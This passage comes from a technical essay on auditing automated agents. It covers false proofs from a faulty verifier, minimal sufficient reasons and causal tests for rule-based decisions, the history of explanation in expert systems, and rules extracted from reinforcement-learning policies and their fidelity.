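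The real program requests 2.0 mm at 7.00 mm and 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm, so it violates the specification. The tool had reported a proof of a property that fails because of the same flaw that causes the stall.

The faulty translator led the tool to prove this specification for 63 programs and refute it for 45. The corrected translator marks a value as unknown when it can't read it, and the tool now leaves all 174 programs to testing. Siboni and colleagues found another error in the specification about grain and waiting time. The tool had compared a fixed formula with itself, so it "proved" the specification for every program regardless of the code, when the correct number was 98.

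An early version of the study reported five proved specifications for the highest-scoring program. The later version reports three.

False proofs are harder to catch than false alarms, because a programmer whose safe program gets a warning has a reason to investigate, while few people investigate a proof. An auditor can check for false proofs by giving the tool programs that clearly break each specification. For example, a program that requests 2 mm for thin slabs and 1 mm for thick ones should fail the first monotonicity specification.

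Another safeguard is to write the same rules in two ways and use a solver to compare them. *MANTRA* (2026) does this for agents that use tools. One version describes when each tool can run and what it changes. The other lists checks, such as whether the agent looks up the inventory before it assigns a warehouse worker to pick an item. The solver, Z3, searches for a short run on which the two versions conflict. This method misses any mistake that both versions share, as does comparing two implementations of a labelling function.

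### Where a log would have helped

An auditor could have found the stall from a log, without translating the code. The auditor would need a predicate such as "the slab is as thick after the pass as before", and a temporal monitor could raise an alarm when this is true twice in a row. This is an inference from how the stall works; the study did not test it.

The predicate has to compare thickness rather than the whole state. The simulator's state includes a pass count, which presumably rises even during a stall, so a predicate for "the same state occurred twice" would never be true.

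The 1 mm threshold is in the simulator, so a solver that has only the program's code can't detect that a request for 0.7 mm does nothing. Someone has to know about the threshold and include it in a specification. The log shows the unchanged thickness even if nobody knew about the threshold.

However, the log reveals the stall only after it has begun, when a real slab would already be cooling in the mill. It also doesn't cover thicknesses that haven't occurred yet. A single stalled run can still help with both problems, because an auditor can turn it into a progress specification and check every other program against that specification before anyone uses the program.

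## Why an accurate trace may not give the reason

If a log is complete and unaltered, and a replay confirms every entry, an auditor can see which facts the agent tested and which rule fired. But someone who asks for the reason behind a decision may want to know which of those facts mattered, what would have changed the outcome, or why the shop has the rule.

### Facts that made no difference

When the claim for 250 has no flag and no approval, R0 and R1 fail, R2 fires, and the agent escalates it. The log lists three facts behind this result: no approval, no flag, and an amount over 200. A customer who reads the log might think that her lack of a flag contributed to the escalation. It made no difference, because R1 would have escalated the claim if there had been a flag.

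A minimal sufficient reason leaves such facts out. Let v be the actual case and τ(v) the agent's decision on it. A set S of facts from v is a sufficient reason if the following holds:

For every possible case x, if x agrees with v on all the facts in S, then τ(x) = τ(v).

The set S is minimal if removing any one of its facts makes a different decision possible. An auditor can find a minimal set by removing the facts one at a time and putting back any whose removal has this effect.

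| Fact dropped | What the agent could then do | Keep the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Refund through R0 | Yes |
| No flag | Escalate through R1 or R2 | No |
| Amount over 200 | Refund through R3 or deny through R4 | Yes |

The minimal sufficient reason is therefore "no approval and an amount over 200".

*Decision trees*, which apply one test at a time and let each answer determine the next test, have the same problem. People usually explain a tree's decision by listing the tests on the path it took. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that this list can be far longer than the reason. One example is a function that returns "yes" if at least one of m facts is true. A tree for this function tests one fact, stops if it is true, and otherwise tests another. On the longest path to "yes", the first m − 1 facts are false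 and the last is true. The path has m tests, but the last fact alone is a sufficient reason. Reordering the tests doesn't help, since some fact has to come last. If a shop escalated claims that showed any of 20 warning signs, the log for a claim with only the last sign tested would also list the absence of the other 19, which is irrelevant to the decision.

The problem is common in practice. Izza and colleagues found redundant tests in most of the trees they took from textbooks and surveys. In published trees that other researchers had optimised to be small, between 55% and 75% of the paths had at least one redundant test. One of those paths tests five facts, although two of them settle the decision. The amount varies a lot between trees. One learning program produced a tree for rating cars in which 86% of the paths had a redundant test, and a tree for handwritten digits in which none of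 the 61 paths did.

Removing the redundancy takes little computation for trees. Izza and colleagues use essentially the procedure in the table above, and its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of facts. They also show how to include some kinds of background knowledge, which can shorten a reason. For example, if staff can never approve a claim on a flagged account, the flag alone is a sufficient reason to escalate.

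The refund rules are a *decision list*, an ordered list of rules with a default at the end. Decision lists are harder to explain than decision trees. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal sufficient reason for every decision list unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is difficult because a rule fires only if all the earlier rules fail, and each of them may fail in several ways. Even finding out whether a list can ever return "yes" may require searching through many combinations. The proof turns a set of logical requirements into a list. Each requirement becomes a rule that returns "no" when a case breaks it, and the default returns "yes". The list can return "yes" only if some case meets every requirement, and deciding whether such a case exists is a standard hard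 problem.

Problems that are hard in this sense often have easy instances. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 decision lists, with between 6 and 2,055 rules each, on 72 datasets. Their program found every minimal sufficient reason for every example in the data, taking less than half an hour per list on a laptop. Most examples had only one such reason. The lists came from a learning algorithm, and each made a single decision per case. The result is therefore encouraging for the refund agent, but it doesn't cover agents that fire many rules in sequence.

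### When the shorter reason is the wrong one

A minimal sufficient reason can consist of facts the agent never tested. Suppose a manager has approved the refund of 80. R0 fires, and an interpreter that stops at the first match tests nothing else. The approval is a minimal sufficient reason for the refund. Another is the combination of no flag, an amount of at most 200, a receipt, and a purchase within 30 days, because with those facts the agent pays whether or not there is an approval. An auditor who reported this second reason would be wrong about how the agent reached the refund.

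Izza and colleagues avoid this by accepting only reasons made up of tests on the path taken through the tree. They also keep the tests in their general form. "The amount is over 200" is more useful than "the amount is 250" because it also explains the decision on a claim for 300.

Some audits need the redundant facts. An auditor checking whether the agent consulted the fraud list before every escalation needs the "no flag" entry, even though the flag couldn't have changed the decision. The shop should therefore keep the full log and compute the shorter reason from it on request.

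### Two rules with the same result

Now suppose the account in the claim for 250 does have a flag. R1, R2, R3 and R4 all match, R1 ranks highest, and the agent escalates. The customer finds out that the flag was a mistake and complains that the mistake caused the escalation.

Lawyers often start with the *but-for test*, under which an event caused a result if the result would not have happened without it. The flag and the amount both fail this test, because R2 would have escalated the claim without the flag, and R1 would still have escalated it if the amount had been 150. The missing approval is the only fact that passes, although the flag and the amount together clearly explain the escalation.

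This happens because the decision is *overdetermined*, meaning that it had more than one sufficient reason. Here the minimal ones are "no approval and a flag" and "no approval and an amount over 200". Ignatiev and Marques-Silva pair such reasons with *contrastive explanations*, which are minimal sets of facts that could change the decision if they were different. The two for this claim are the missing approval alone, and the flag and amount together. Each minimal sufficient reason is a minimal set that includes at least one fact from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. An auditor who has all the explanations of one kind can therefore calculate all those of the other.

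The customer can learn from the contrastive explanations what would have had to be different, but not whether the flag caused the escalation. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation for cases like this. It keeps the but-for test but lets the person applying it hold some other features of the situation fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, those features have to stay as they actually were. The definition also requires a cause to have no unnecessary parts.

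For the flag, the test works like this:

1. In the actual run, R2 did not fire, because R1 outranked it. The auditor holds this fixed.
2. The auditor takes away the flag. R1 no longer matches and R2 still doesn't fire, so the agent moves on to R3 and pays.
3. The result has changed, so the flag is a cause of the escalation.

The amount fails the same test, because R1 still fires if the auditor lowers the amount to 150 and holds any other features at their actual values. The definition therefore agrees with the log, which records that R1 fired because of the flag.

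However, this answer depends on what the auditor puts in the model. If the model contains only the facts and the decision, the auditor can't hold "R2 did not fire" fixed. Under the 2015 version of the definition, the flag and the amount then count as one cause together, and neither is a cause alone. Under the 2005 version, each is a cause. To get the more specific answer, the auditor has to add to the model which rules matched and which one fired, both of which are in the explanation log.

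The simple but-for test is still the right one for some questions, such as how many escalations the shop would have avoided without the fraud list. Suppose R1 fired 40 times in March, and R2 was also in the conflict set 25 of those times. The flag caused all 40 escalations in Halpern's sense, but without the list the shop would have avoided only 15, because R2 would have escalated the other 25.

### Testing what a decision depended on

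All of these tests compare the actual run with one that didn't happen. This is why *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing the evidence and steps behind the behaviour of agents built on language models, distinguishes between using something and depending on it. Software can log that a step used a document, but someone has to infer whether the step depended on it, by replay, ablation (running the agent again with something removed), fault injection (adding a deliberate error), or tracking how information flows through the program. More detailed logging wouldn't change this, because it follows from how the survey defines dependence.

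They make one exception for steps that the surrounding software starts in response to an event. The software can log that the event triggered the step, since the step would not have started otherwise. This exception covers only that particular step. For example, the rule engine can log that R1 triggered this call to the escalation desk, but that doesn't mean the customer would have avoided escalation without R1, because R2 would have made a similar call.

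Wang and colleagues also label recorded relations by their origin. For the refund agent, "the agent read the flag" is *instrumented*, because the software recorded it directly, while "the escalation depended on the flag" is *inferred*. An agent's own statement of why it acted is *declared*, which they treat as the weakest kind. Claims about responsibility are also inferred, since a log can show that one agent sent a message but not that the outcome would have been different without it. An auditor could use the same labels in a report so that readers don't mistake a conclusion about dependence for a log entry.

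Inference of this kind is much easier for a rule-based agent than for a language model. The refund agent draws no random numbers, so an auditor can change one fact, run the rules again, and get a definite answer almost immediately. The main obstacle is missing inputs. Suppose the agent looked up the receipt only when it reached R3. The log for a claim that R1 escalated would contain no receipt, so an auditor who removed the flag and lowered the amount couldn't tell whether the agent would have paid. A log that is complete enough to replay the actual run may therefore lack inputs needed for a changed run.

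Lango and Dušek (2025) tried a but-for test on people's understanding of code in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*. They had language models write rule-based Python programs that turn facts into text. Given Chopin's birthplace and year of birth, for example, a program might produce "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." The finished programs averaged 168 lines and run without a language model.

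Two software engineers, one with two years of experience and one with more than ten, studied a program written by GPT-4.1. They then received 25 examples of its input and output, each with one randomly highlighted word, and named the line of code that produced the word. An answer was correct if removing that line made the word disappear from the output. The engineers were correct every time and took 9.6 seconds per example on average. They also corrected all the outputs in which human reviewers had found missing facts, nearly always in under five minutes.

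These results show that experienced programmers can trace the output of a short program quickly. With only two engineers and no comparison group, they don't show how much of this is due to the rules. An engineer could also pass the test without finding the code that chose the highlighted word, because removing a line that adds a whole clause removes every word in that clause.

In another respect the test is too strict, because it has the same weakness as any but-for test. On the flagged claim for 250, an engineer would correctly name R1 as the rule that escalated it. If someone then deleted R1, R2 would still escalate the claim, so the engineer would fail the test. The engineers noticed that the generated program had some unused code, but the results don't show whether it also had lines that could each produce the same result if the other were deleted.

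### Reasons that aren't in the rules

Even if an auditor knows exactly which facts caused a decision, the rule that connects those facts to the decision may seem arbitrary. When William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975, he came across a rule in the program against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. He understood every word of the rule but not why it was correct.

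In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey supplies the steps missing from the rule. Tetracycline binds to growing bone and teeth, which permanently discolours the teeth, a change people consider undesirable. MYCIN could answer a WHY question only with its rules and goals, so it could cite the rule but not justify it. Clancey was trying to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, who needed such justifications to understand and remember the rules.

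A rule's justification also matters in unusual cases. An earlier version of the article, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, points out that an expert can break a rule in such a case because he can reason about its justification. For example, a doctor might accept stained teeth if a child had a life-threatening infection and no other drug would work. MYCIN had no basis for weighing the staining against the infection.

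Some conditions in MYCIN's rules aren't evidence for the conclusion. One rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. According to Clancey, the age condition is there only so that the program can assume younger patients aren't alcoholics instead of asking. A trace would list both conditions alike, and a reader could easily conclude that being over 17 was a risk factor for the infection. The order of MYCIN's questions can also be misleading, because it often depended on the order in which people had entered the rules and may not have a medical reason.

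An auditor can check whether an agent followed its rules without knowing why those rules exist, but needs to know the reason for a rule to judge whether it still makes sense. Suppose the shop has a 30-day limit because its supplier accepts returns for 30 days. If the supplier extends this to 60 days, the agent will keep denying claims made on day 45, and its log will show that it applied R3 and R4 correctly each time.

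William Swartout's XPLAIN, described in 1983, was an attempt to keep the justification. Swartout applied it to a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program's builders gave XPLAIN a model of medical causes and general principles for treatment instead of writing the rules directly. In the model, for example, both digitalis and high calcium make heart cells more likely to fire on their own, which can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. One principle was to lower the dose when a patient has a condition that adds to a harmful effect of the drug. XPLAIN combined the two into a step that checks the patient's calcium level and lowers the dose if the level is high, and it recorded how it had derived that step. If a doctor asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN could use this record to explain the danger.

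Its explanations accurately described how the program was produced, while a comment added to a finished rule may not describe how that rule came about. But someone had to write the model and the principles, and a mistake in either would affect both the advice and its justification. The method also can't recover unrecorded reasons for existing rules. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct.

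Clancey later became more sceptical that a rule has one correct justification. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he writes that he and his colleagues had thought of justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct. By 1993 he preferred to call them *design rationales*, which record what was wrong with an earlier version of a model and how people had used it. People can give many reasons for or against the same rule, and those reasons can change with circumstances. A dated note that the shop set the limit at 30 days because of its supplier's terms would be more useful to an auditor than a general defence of time limits, because the auditor can check whether those terms still apply.

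In their 1992 work on reconstructive explanation, Michael Wick and William Thompson argued that human experts often explain a conclusion by building a new argument for it instead of retelling how they reached it. Their program, Rex, took an expert system's conclusion and some of the evidence behind it, then used a separate body of knowledge to construct a new explanation that a non-specialist could follow. One of their examples was a diagnosis of problems with a concrete dam.

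Reconstructed explanations can be much easier to understand than a list of rules, but they can give an auditor the wrong idea of what the agent did. Suppose the refund agent denies a claim for swimwear on day 45 because it is late. A program with access to the shop's terms could explain that customers can't return swimwear for hygiene reasons. This would be true and would justify the denial, but the agent has no rule about swimwear. It would have paid the same claim on day 12 with a receipt. An auditor can therefore use Rex-style explanations to check whether a decision is defensible, but still needs the log to find out why the agent made it.

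### Thousands of rules

These difficulties grow with the number of rules. XCON was a rule-based system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which parts a computer order needed and how they fit together. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. The system still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

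At that rate, DEC's staff changed about 3,100 rules a year, or around 12 every working day. About 19 million pairs of rules could have interacted through working memory. The product knowledge in the rules had become too complex for one person to maintain.

An auditor could have read any single entry in such a system's log, but explaining one choice could mean following a long chain of rules back to the order, because the facts that a rule matched often came from rules that had fired earlier. Neither of the encouraging results above covers this situation. Lango and Dušek's engineers worked with a much shorter program, and the longest decision list that Ignatiev and Marques-Silva explained had a third as many rules and made only one decision per case.

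DEC responded with a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit" (R1 was XCON's original name). In the old system, programmers often had to control the order in which rules fired indirectly, by adding conditions to rules and relying on the interpreter to favor more specific ones. In RIME, each rule has a stated role in a standard procedure. Some rules propose the next operation, others reject proposals or choose between them, and others carry out the chosen operation. RIME also groups rules by the part of the task they handle.

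This made it possible for maintainers to specialise in one part of the product range. It would also make a log easier to read, because an auditor could see whether a rule had proposed or rejected an operation without working it out from the rule's conditions. However, DEC was still writing XCON's successor when Soloway and colleagues assessed it, so they evaluated its potential to be easier to maintain, not years of experience with it. Grouping rules doesn't remove every interaction between them. A disk drive needs power and cabinet space, so changing the rules that select drives can affect the rules for both.

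Clancey reached a similar design in medicine with NEOMYCIN, the successor to MYCIN that he worked on from 1979. He separated the general procedure for diagnosis from the medical facts it used, which made the reasons for the order of questions explicit. He later described the drawbacks of also spelling out the exact conditions behind a rule. For example, NEOMYCIN had a general rule to ask broad questions before specific ones. The designers could have replaced it with the exact conditions that make this worthwhile, such as the doctor being in a hurry and the finding being rare. But the program would then have needed information about both, and it would no longer have applied the rule in other situations where it might have helped.

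## Rules extracted from learned policies

XCON's rules were hard to follow, but they were the rules the computer ran. Many newer agents have no rules to read. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives rewards for some of them, and adjusts itself to earn more. The result is a *policy*, a function that returns an action for each state. A neural network usually computes this function, so an auditor who opens the file finds thousands of learned numbers instead of rules with conditions.

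Researchers can extract rules that imitate a learned policy network. An operator can replace the network with these rules, which creates an ordinary rule-based agent, or let the network keep choosing actions and use the rules only to describe its behavior. In the second case, a mistake in the rules doesn't change what the agent does, but it can mislead the auditor.

### From behaviour to rules

Cart-pole, a standard test problem, illustrates the steps. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn.

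1. *Choose a vocabulary of states.* Dividing each number into four ranges gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations, or symbols.
2. *Record behaviour.* Run the policy and log each state with the action taken.
3. *Fit rules.* If the network pushed right on 15 of its 20 visits to a symbol, the rule for that symbol could be "push right". A program that learns decision trees picks its own ranges at this step, choosing the thresholds that best separate the recorded actions.
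4. *Measure agreement.* Compare the rules with the network on states that played no part in the fitting.

The usual measure of agreement is *fidelity*, the share of test states on which the rules and the network choose the same action. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) takes this measure from a 1995 list of criteria by Andrews and colleagues. The same list includes *consistency*, which means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples alike.

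Fidelity depends heavily on the vocabulary. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted decision trees from networks that steer simulated drones. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations matched the networks on 78.2% of states. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages from nearby drones raised fidelity to 97.9%.

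Extracted rules can have high fidelity, meaning they usually choose the same action as the original network, and still perform badly. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a simple model that matched a network's choices in the game MsPacman 82.9% of the time but played badly. In RoadRunner, a tree with a fidelity of only 54.7% played better than its network. Fidelity and performance can differ like this because one wrong move can lose a game, while many other disagreements make no difference.

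### VIPER: weighting mistakes by their cost

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) took this into account when fitting the tree in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their algorithm, VIPER, builds on the earlier DAGGER algorithm.

A tree trained only on recorded runs of the network may make a mistake and reach states that the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow. DAGGER addresses this by letting the current tree play and recording what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. It adds these examples to the data, trains a new tree, and repeats the process many times.

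VIPER also uses the network's *Q-function*, which estimates the total future reward after each possible action. It gives each state s a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the future reward if the network chooses the action, and min Q(s, a) is the future reward after the worst available action a. In each round, VIPER draws training examples in proportion to their weights. If the pole is nearly upright, and the better push leads to a future reward of 100 and the worse one to 98, the weight is 100 − 98 = 2. If the pole is about to fall and the rewards are 100 and 5, the weight is 100 − 5 = 95, so VIPER draws that state almost 50 times as often.

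Bastani and colleagues prove that counting all mistakes equally can favour the wrong policy. In their example, an agent in a corridor earns the largest reward by going left and turning off just before the end, and slightly less by going all the way to the right. A policy that always goes left differs from the best policy only at the turn but earns nothing, while one that always goes right earns nearly the maximum despite differing at almost every step.

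The weighting also made the trees smaller. On a version of the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted policy performs badly if the tree can't approximate the network well.

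### What VIPER's proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree played perfectly in tests. They then translated the tree and the game's physics into constraints and used the solver Z3 to search for a case where the ball is lost. Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

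Adding a node that chooses a safer action there fixes the problem, and so does making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof holds for the modelled game, provided the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its speed is within stated limits. The cart-pole proof is narrower, since it covers only the first ten time steps and a linear approximation of the physics.

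None of these proofs applies to the network. The network didn't fail on the counterexample where the tree failed, but Bastani and colleagues write that they can't tell whether it fails on others. Copying the network introduced a fault into the tree, and it could also have left out a fault that the network has.

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" uses decision trees because neural networks are much harder to check. One of its tests measured how far a state in Pong can change before the policy's action changes. The test took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network trained on the same game, a specialised solver took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and hit a one-hour limit on the fifth.

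If the operator deploys the tree, the auditor needs a proof about the tree, not about the network it was trained to imitate. The tree may still be impractical to read. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify such trees one edit at a time. After each edit, they run the policy again and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that performance hasn't dropped by more than an allowed margin. The pruned tree is a new program, so the operator would have to repeat any earlier proof.

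Testing whether people can read the extracted rules is expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring a policy's running time and memory use instead. These are easy to compare, but a small, fast program can still be hard to read.

### When the network stays in charge

If the network still controls the agent after the rules are extracted, a proof about the rules applies to the agent only if the two are connected. The strongest connection is exact equivalence. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts certain networks into trees that always choose the same action, so an operator can verify the tree and run the network. Verification was up to 21 times faster on one small control task and twice as fast on another.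 However, each test in the trees compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, which suits a solver better than a human reader. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a similar trade-off for rule lists. Its complete list always agrees with the network, while a shorter selection is easier to understand but has lower fidelity.

An auditor could instead test each extracted rule against the network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that this check is co-NP-complete for a common type of network. One counterexample refutes a rule, but no known method can confirm every true rule in a reasonable time on large networks.

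The remaining option is to argue from fidelity, and the drone study shows how weak that argument can be. Farooq and Iqbal used a program to calculate a 0.3% chance of a collision under the extracted trees, against a limit of 1%. They also give a bound for the networks:

collision risk of the networks ≤ collision risk of the trees + H × ε

H is the number of steps in a run, and ε is the share of states on which the tree and the network disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the second term is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. To keep the bound below the 1% limit, the trees would have to match the networks on about 99.997% of states.

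Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 runs and found collisions in 0.2% of them. The trees and networks differed more in other results. The trees had a calculated 43.8% chance of reaching all three targets, while the networks reached them in 48.2% of runs. The simulation estimates the networks' collision rate without the trees, so the proof adds little to the evidence that the networks are safe. The trees may be more useful for finding the conditions behind risky moves. Each tree has about 1,800 decision nodes, but Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract only the parts that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

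Descriptive rules can also suggest tests. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts rules from policies whose actions are continuous, such as how hard to push, and mirrors them, so that a rule for a pole leaning right becomes one for a pole leaning left. If the agent does better when the mirrored rule overrides the network, the network has a weakness in that situation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) explains the agent's behaviour using an extracted tree as a stand-in, so its explanations can be no more faithful than the tree.

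Even perfect fidelity wouldn't show how the network chooses its actions. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ internally, for example in which inputs they rely on. A rule based on the pole's angle can therefore predict the network's action perfectly even if the network relies on other inputs.

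### Six predicates for one audit

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint from September 2026, tests how much extracted rules reveal about several agents trained on the same task. Liu trained eight agents on cart-pole and eight on Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing upwards. Within each task, the agents differed only in their random seeds. Both are small control tasks, so the study's numbers may not carry over to larger systems.

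Liu set the vocabulary before training any agent. He or she collected sample states from an agent that acted at random, and used three cut points to divide each number in the state into four ranges. Cart-pole has four numbers and Acrobot has six, which gives vocabularies of 256 and 4,096 symbols. All agents on a task shared the same fixed cut points. When each agent had its own cut points, the same symbol could stand for different states.

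A symbol and an action became a rule if the agent had taken that action at least 8 times when visiting that symbol, and on at least 70% of its visits. An earlier trial required 90%, and so few rules qualified that a policy built from them fell back on a network's choice for every decision.

Liu then measured six properties separately and called them *predicates*.

| Predicate | What Liu tested | Result on cart-pole |
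|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Hash chain and exact replay | Passed |
| Lossless coding | Rebuilding the trace from a compressed copy | Exact, but the copy was 8.4% larger than with ordinary compression |
| Rule coverage | Share of new steps that have a rule | 48% on average for one agent's rules; 98% for all eight sets combined |
| Behavioural agreement | Share of fresh states where two agents choose the same action | 51.4% for one pair |
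| Composition quality | Score of a policy that combines all eight rule sets | 206 out of 500 |
| Value-model reliability | Whether estimates of future reward are usable | Failed; a policy based on them scored 9 |

The results are mixed, so Liu argues against averaging them into one auditability score. The worst cart-pole agent scored 131, but its records passed the integrity checks, as did those of the agents that scored 500. The combined policy beat the agent with the best training score by 42 points, but four of the eight agents scored 500 on their own.

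### Similar rules, different actions

Liu compares rule sets by their *Jaccard score*, the number of rules that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two sets of 100 rules each that share 72 rules would score 72/128, or about 0.56. The average over all 28 pairs of cart-pole agents was also about 0.56.

Liu measured behavioural agreement for only one pair of agents, whose rule sets scored 0.58. The two rule sets gave the same action for all 77 symbols they shared, but on 10,000 fresh states, half from each agent's runs, the agents chose the same action 51.4% of the time. Always guessing the more common action of the agent whose run the state came from would have been right 51.3% of the time.

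Liu's result shows that two agents can have similar rules and still agree no more often than a crude guess would. Liu concludes more broadly that rule overlap carries no information about behavioural agreement, but one pair of agents can't establish that. The pair consists of the worst agent and one of the best, so other pairs might agree more often.

Coarse ranges can produce this result. Suppose two agents visit all the states within a symbol equally often. One pushes right except when the pole's angle is in the lowest 30% of the symbol's range, and the other except when it is in the highest 30%. Both get the rule "push right" with a confidence of 70%, but they choose the same action in only 40% of the states. The lowest and highest ranges also have no outer limit, so a symbol can cover very different positions of the cart.

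The two agents also spent their time in different states. In states from the weaker agent's runs, the stronger one chose the same push 4,994 times out of 5,000, while the weaker one divided its choices almost evenly. In states from the stronger agent's runs, the weaker one always pushed in the opposite direction. Liu treats this as one possible explanation and the coarse ranges as another. Finer ranges would help distinguish between these explanations, but Liu tried only four ranges per number.

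The rules also differ from the networks because Liu extracted them from actions taken during training, when the agents chose partly at random, but tested agreement using each trained network's preferred action. On Acrobot, extracting the rules again from the networks' preferred actions raised the combined policy's score from −443 to −142, where −500 is the worst possible. An auditor who wants to describe a deployed network should therefore record it choosing actions the same way it does in deployment.

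### Training an agent under its own rules

Liu originally hoped that extracted rules could guide training. When a rule covered the current state, the agent had to take the rule's action; otherwise it chose freely. The table gives the cart-pole scores. The last two columns show scores for the same trained network, tested first with the rules still overriding its actions and then without them.

| Seed | Trained without rules | Trained under rules, rules on | Trained under rules, rules off |
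|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 130 | 387 | 238 |
| 29 | 131 | 294 | 365 |
| 43 | 154 | 500 | 218 |
| 101 | 201 | 149 | 80 |
| 11 | 500 | 182 | 128 |
| 149 | 500 | 96 | 486 |
| 211 | 500 | 403 | 121 |
| 307 | 500 | 161 | 165 |
| Average | 327 | 272 | 225 |

With the rules on, three seeds improved and five got worse, including all four that had reached 500 without them. Those four could not have improved, because 500 is the maximum.

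The rules interfered with learning. The training method makes actions more likely if they led to high rewards. When a rule forces an action, its probability is already 100%, so the network learns nothing from that step. Rules forced the action on 37% to 74% of training steps.

The rules also generated some of the evidence used to support them. Every 50 episodes, the program extracted rules again from everything the agent had done in training so far, including actions that a rule had forced. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from these forced actions. The agent never tried the alternatives in those states, so it couldn't collect evidence against a rule. Across all eight seeds, the program never withdrew a rule or changed the action it required.

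This may be why the effect varied so much. A rule preserves whatever the agent preferred when the program first extracted it, whether or not that was a good choice. For seed 43, the rules accounted for most of the gain, since the network scored only 218 without them. For seed 149, the network had learned to score 486, but the rules overrode it and lowered the score to 96. Liu didn't measure how much of the damage came from each kind of interference.

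With the constraint, the share of new steps with a rule rose from 48% to 76% on average. But on those steps, the network's own choice matched the rule only 68% of the time, down from 89% without the constraint. An auditor who looked only at coverage would have thought the constraint was working, even though it made the rules a worse description of the network.

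## How auditing a learned model differs

Extracted rules describe a network from the outside. An auditor with a copy of the network can also look inside it by saving every number it calculates, known as its *activations*. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, each of the 80 layers outputs a vector of 8,192 numbers. Saving only these vectors gives about 655,000 numbers for every word or piece of a word in a text.

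A complete recording of a learned model's internal activity doesn't by itself explain how the model works. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine neuroscientists who can record every neuron in a brain and change any of them at will. Many philosophers and psychologists have argued that these scientists would still be far from understanding thought. People who study artificial neural networks are already in this position, limited only by computing power.

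The refund agent's log contains "no approval" and "amount over 200" because a programmer wrote those predicates, and an auditor has to test whether they are adequate. Suppose the shop replaces the agent's five rules with a network trained on past decisions. The auditor can record every number the network computes between the claim and the refund, but none is labeled "approval", so someone has to build the predicates before anyone can test them.

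### Building a vocabulary from activations

An auditor can build a predicate by training a *probe*. The auditor collects claims with and without an approval, saves the network's activations for each, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new claims, its output can serve as the predicate "the network's state indicates an approval". Training requires labelled examples, so a probe finds only what the auditor already thought to look for.

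A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rewrite each vector of activations as a sum of a few *features* from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and its value is how strong that direction is in a given vector. The features initially have no names, so researchers often give a language model the passages in which a feature is strongest and ask it to label the feature.

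These labels can mislead in the same way as the procedure names McDermott criticised. A label describes the examples the language model was given, so a feature labelled "manager approves refund" might respond to any message from a manager, including refusals, if the strongest examples happened to be approvals.

Most of these tools also assume that a network stores each concept along a straight line. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders and several other common methods calculate a feature's value by projecting activations onto a line. But Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its length to store the symbol's position. The same line can then hold information about several positions at once. As of 2025, they knew of no case where researchers had found a causal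 variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model.

Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property:

- *Information.* The part carries information about the property.
- *Use.* The system uses that information to perform the task.
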